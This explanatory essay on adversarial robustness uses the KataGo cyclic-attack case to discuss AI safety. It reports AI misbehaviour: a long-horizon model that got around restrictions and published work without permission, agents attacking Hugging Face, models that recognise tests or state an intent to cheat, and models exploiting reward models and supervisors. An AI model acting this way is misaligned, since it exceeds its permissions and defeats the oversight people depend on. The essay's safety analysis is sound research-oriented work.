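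This argument contains two claims that need different amounts of evidence. The weaker claim is that a system can be far better than people at a task and still make mistakes that amateurs avoid. One example is enough to establish this, and KataGo is one. The result was not obvious in advance. Adam Gleave has recalled that when he started the project, about half the people who gave him an opinion thought he was extremely unlikely to find such a weakness, while the rest thought weaknesses obviously existed and weren't worth demonstrating. Gleave expected weaknesses to exist but didn't know how hard they would be to find. Afterwards, he thought that larger networks and more training improve robustness less than he had believed.

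The stronger claim is that other domains will be harder. It depends on Go being an unusually easy place to build a robust system.

### Is Go an easy case?

Tseng and colleagues consider Go an easy case for defending an AI system, partly because KataGo is so skilled. When they wrote in 2024, Go programs were far better than people, while image classifiers and language models struggled to outperform people even on typical inputs. But KataGo's skill makes Go an easy case only if skill protects against attack, and the experiments provide little evidence that it does. As the team's own networks got stronger at ordinary Go, they became more vulnerable to the original cyclic adversary. So a less skilled system in another domain may not be more vulnerable than KataGo.

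A Go attacker is also limited to legal moves, at most 361 points or a pass on each turn, whereas someone attacking a chatbot can write anything. But nobody can check every case in either domain. In Go, 150 turns with about 200 choices each allow some 10<sup>345</sup> sequences of moves, and a chatbot message of 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000 could take 10<sup>5000</sup> forms. KataGo lost because one plan kept working in many variations, and we can't judge from the number of legal moves how likely that is in other systems.

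Go is a contest, so skill and robustness should not conflict in principle. A perfect player would be both the strongest and the hardest to exploit. In image classification, by contrast, some researchers argue that a classifier has to give up some ordinary accuracy to become robust, because it gains accuracy from details that an attacker can easily alter. In practice, the Go network that went through nine rounds of defense did lose some ordinary strength, so a real network with limited training may have to give up some skill for robustness even in Go.

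Some features of Go help an attacker. The computer scores every game automatically, which gives an adversary a clear reward to learn from. KataGo also has to reply to every move, while a chatbot can refuse a strange request or ask a person for help. It is reasonable to guess that AI systems in other domains will be harder to attack, but the Go results don't show this. Tseng and colleagues recommend measuring robustness in other domains as systems there become superhuman.

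### The attackers' advantages

The adversary could query KataGo's network without limit, and the network never changed. At 600 visits per move, about half of which run KataGo's network, an adversary that makes 150 moves queries it about 45,000 times in a single game, and training takes a great many games. A company that runs its model only on its own servers could limit queries or look for suspicious sequences of them. It could also update the model while an attacker is still learning to beat it, as Tseng and colleagues suggest.

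These protections don't help with models that anyone can download, and they are weaker than they seem for closed systems. People beat FineArt with a plan that an adversary had worked out against KataGo, even though outsiders can't run FineArt's network. Pelrine needed no queries during his games. Limiting queries makes an attack harder to discover but gives little protection once somebody has published one that works on a similar system.

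The cyclic attack was hard to discover. Gleave has said the team considered cancelling the training run that found it, and let it continue partly because they had idle processors. A few days later, the adversary suddenly began to win. An attacker with less time or money might have given up, but a developer using the same run to test KataGo would have missed the weakness if they had stopped at the point when the team considered cancelling it.

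Many AI systems have no determined opponent. Someone who uses KataGo to review ordinary games will rarely meet a vulnerable ring, so the flaw hardly affects them. For such a use, the failure rate in typical conditions matters more than the worst case. But a system can acquire opponents later, as a program that ranks job applications does once applicants learn what raises their ranking. Gleave and his colleagues are most concerned about uses such as automated trading and critical infrastructure, where attackers have a lot to gain.

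### Learning from people instead of self-play

KataGo had little practice with rings because self-play rarely produced them. Language models start from a huge amount of human writing, which describes many strange situations and often explains how to handle them. That should close some gaps, but human data is no guarantee. In Ju and colleagues' study, a convolutional network trained only on human games also misjudged rings.

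David Wu's explanation of the weakness applies beyond self-play. Surrounded groups can fight in an enormous number of ways, and self-play covers the normal ones well enough for the network to learn them. But little of what it learns carries over to groups that form a ring, and rings are too rare for it to learn them separately. Any trained system could have the same trouble with a large family of cases that rarely appears in training, if what it learns from more common cases doesn't carry over. An opponent who can easily bring about those cases can exploit the system. Researchers can only find out by experiment how many such families exist for language models.

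### Watching a system in use

Developers can also monitor a system after release and repair it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case where this worked fairly well. During limited internal use, a model that could work on its own for very long periods sometimes got around restrictions on its actions. In one case it published work without permission, and outsiders copied the work before OpenAI withdrew it. OpenAI's tests before deployment had not caught this kind of behavior.

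OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to retain its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews the model's whole sequence of actions instead of each action separately. The monitor can pause the model and alert the user. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It concluded that no "fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior" and restored limited access.

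The repair depended on having few users at first and on noticing the failures early, and neither is certain. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stays above 99% until a ring is nearly lost, so a monitor relying on that estimate would usually raise the alarm too late. Replaying past failures mainly shows that the safeguards handle those failures, just as KataGo's defenses worked against old adversaries but not against retrained ones.

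### Does size or reasoning help?

KataGo's network is small by current standards, but the most important difference between KataGo and the systems people now worry about seems to be that KataGo can't reason in words. Suppose two groups are in a race, one with 23 liberties and the other with 22. A human player can apply the rule that the group with more liberties normally wins, instead of searching dozens of moves ahead to see which will die. A language model could in principle state the rule, recognize that the position is unusual, and write a program to count the liberties. KataGo can only search, and its search relies on the same network that misjudges rings.

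Larger networks might also have fewer of these weaknesses. One commenter on the first Go attack guessed roughly that Go networks, with about 100 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), may be a thousand times too small to be free of most of them. The guess assumes that Go is about as hard as classifying photographs in a standard test collection, which nobody has established.

Research on language models gives little reason to expect that size alone will make them much more robust. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) notes that models have grown massively while their resistance to attacks has improved much less. The researchers instead studied inference-time compute, the computation a model uses while answering. For a reasoning model, using more of it mostly means working through a problem for longer. They tested two OpenAI models from 2024,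 o1-preview and o1-mini, and varied both the attacker's effort and the model's compute. Longer reasoning made the models more robust in many of the tasks and kinds of attack, but in several areas it did not. Unlike many defenses, it also improved performance on ordinary tasks.

Longer reasoning can help or hurt the same model's robustness, depending on whether its developer deploys it in a way that gives attackers access to the intermediate steps. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) found that longer reasoning improved robustness, or at least did no harm, when only the final answer counted. But when attackers had access to the intermediate steps, longer reasoning reduced robustness in all three settings the researchers tried, presumably because it gave attackers more to exploit.

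*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) tested why extra computation helps in some cases and not others. The researchers used models that take both images and text and had received anywhere from little or no adversarial training to a lot. Extra computation helped most in the models that were already robust, and differences in model size did not explain the results. The researchers hypothesize that a model can make better use of extra reasoning when the parts of an attack resemble something in its training data.

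Some of the Go results fit this pattern. Deeper search helped the nine-round network against the atari adversary much more than it helped the undefended 2022 network against the original cyclic adversary. The comparison is rough, because the two adversaries had learned to beat different networks. Deeper search didn't stop the final adversary, so adversarial training didn't make search effective against every attack.

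These findings weaken the analogy between KataGo and a reasoning model, but it still partly holds. Extra reasoning often helps a model, possibly more than extra search helps KataGo, but it still depends on the model recognizing what matters in the situation. Models have also improved a great deal since o1-preview, so we can't be sure from its results how well a 2026 model would resist an attacker.

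### Blind spots and harmful aims

KataGo fails because it lacks skill in one kind of position. Its network misjudges ring-shaped groups of stones, so its search picks bad moves, even though all of its training pushes it toward winning. Nothing in the results suggests that KataGo conceals an ability or pursues some other goal. The results show that good behavior in tests may not extend to situations the tests didn't cover, but not that a system behaves well only because it is being watched.

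A tester can reproduce KataGo's mistake with the right position and settings, because the network evaluates a position the same way in a test as in a tournament. A model with a hidden aim might recognize a test and behave differently in it, so more tests of the same kind could add to false reassurance. Finding blind spots requires more varied and more determined opponents, while finding hidden aims also requires tests that the model can't distinguish from real use, or a way to examine its internal workings.

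Monitoring a model's reasoning may work better for catching deliberate cheating than for catching blind spots. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example of a model that states in its reasoning that it intends to cheat, which makes the cheating easier to detect. An error caused by a blind spot involves no such intention. The model's reasoning would sincerely reflect its mistaken judgment, much as KataGo rates a ring of stones as safe when it is about to be captured, and a monitor with the same blind spot would miss the error.

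Blind spots and deception can lead to the same bad outcome, and a developer has to guard against both. But a developer who took the Go results as evidence of deception would look for the wrong cause. Fixing every known blind spot would also teach the developer little about whether a model hides its aims.

### When training supplies the opponent

A blind spot can also do damage without a human attacker, when one model trains to score well with another. In a common method for training language models, people compare a model's answers, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their preferences. The first model then trains to get high scores from the reward model. This pushes it toward whatever answers score highly, including ones the reward model overrates.

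Let $r(x)$ be the true quality of an answer $x$, and let $e(x)$ be the reward model's error. Training looks for

$$\max_x\,[\,r(x)+e(x)\,],$$

so it favors answers that the reward model overrates as well as answers that are good. Suppose there are 10,000 possible answers. The reward model scores 9,999 of them correctly, and the best of these deserves its score of 0.90. It gives the last one, which is worthless, a score of 0.95. Its average error is then less than 0.0001, and a check of 100 random answers would include the mistake only 1% of the time. But a training process that finds the highest score will settle on the worthless answer.

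Gleave and his colleagues wrote that one of the main implications of the Go attack concerns the supervision of advanced AI. Many proposals for controlling such AI use a helper system to supervise the main one. If the helper is vulnerable to attack, the main system can score higher by exploiting it than by doing the task. They proposed research on supervision methods that would still work if the helper had such flaws.

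A critic replied that ordinary training with human feedback already handles this problem. If the main model learns to exploit the reward model, people see the bad answers and rate them low, and the developers retrain the reward model. The flaw then requires extra human ratings but need not cause lasting harm. Gleave mostly accepted this argument for the standard method. He thought that, at worst, the model would keep moving from one exploit to the next, which would make it useless but probably not very dangerous.

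He still saw two difficulties. The amount of human feedback needed might grow very steeply as tasks get harder. The correction also depends on people recognizing bad answers, which they may not be able to do when the work is too complex. One possible solution is for the helper to flag suspicious answers as uncertain so that developers can handle them separately, but detecting such answers reliably is also hard.

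The nine rounds of attack and defense in Go repeated a similar cycle in better conditions. The computer scored every game correctly, so the victim always received accurate corrections, yet it remained vulnerable to new attacks. This makes the critic's answer less reassuring. However, the developers of a language model control both models. They can stop training early, and they commonly penalize the main model for moving too far from its starting point, which limits how thoroughly it can search for mistakes. A hostile attacker's search would not be restricted in these ways.

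### Safety cases

AI developers have begun to rely less on test scores alone. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) discusses safety cases, which safety-critical industries have long used. In a safety case, the developer presents an organized argument, which others can challenge, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer can cite test results but must also explain why they support the claim.

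Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote an early misalignment safety case for Claude Opus 4. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes it as the first from a leading AI company to address the risk that a model might act against its developers' intentions. The work took six months and drew on information from hundreds of people. The 60-page report covers nine representative ways the model could contribute to a catastrophe.

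Such arguments traditionally try to show that a model cannot cause serious harm, is not inclined to, or would be stopped by safeguards. Bowman found this approach inadequate for current models, which could already "do a lot of quite scary things" if nobody monitored them. While working with a real deployment, he also found constraints that had not come up in hypothetical exercises.

A safety case has to do more than identify a danger. In 2023, a safety case for KataGo could have correctly listed attacks on rings, and KataGo would still have lost to new versions of the attack. The case would also have needed evidence that the defense worked against the whole family of such attacks.

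In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run for their most capable models. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be difficult, because new and complex behavior emerges as models become more capable.

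The proposal followed a July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment. Several address models that exploit their own training. Under these, developers should check training tasks for flaws, penalize attempts to cheat the scoring, and keep automated graders from seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that the model doesn't learn to hide things from monitors. Developers should also track whether models recognize that they are being tested, and set limits beyond which work must stop.

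*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by 卜 for a Chinese financial news site, describes how people would review the documents. A member of another team writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the argument, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and each can veto the run. If staff don't respond to a high-priority alert in time, training pauses automatically. If someone discovers a new problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a security flaw, this triggers a plan to pause all the affected runs.

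The dissenting report comes closest to what the Go researchers did, because it makes somebody responsible for proving the argument wrong. Its value depends on what the dissenter can do. Nobody would have found the ring weakness by reading KataGo's test results. The researchers found it because they had access to the network, a large computing budget and permission to keep attacking. The rule about new problems is equally important, because a published attack can undermine the argument about a system even if the system hasn't changed.

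By November 2026, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before public release. It trained its most capable models without live internet access and had teams of its strongest models try to break through the barriers around them. Such attacks are a more demanding test than a fixed list of checks, but an attacker that hasn't practiced on a particular system can make it look much safer than it is, as the original cyclic adversary did with ELF OpenGo.

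OpenAI also relies on several layers of protection, so that if one fails, another may prevent the harm. Extra layers help less when they share the same weaknesses. Similarly, checking one Go program's judgment against another's helps little when both misjudge rings. A developer who uses similar models as safeguards therefore has to test whether the same input can defeat several of them at once.
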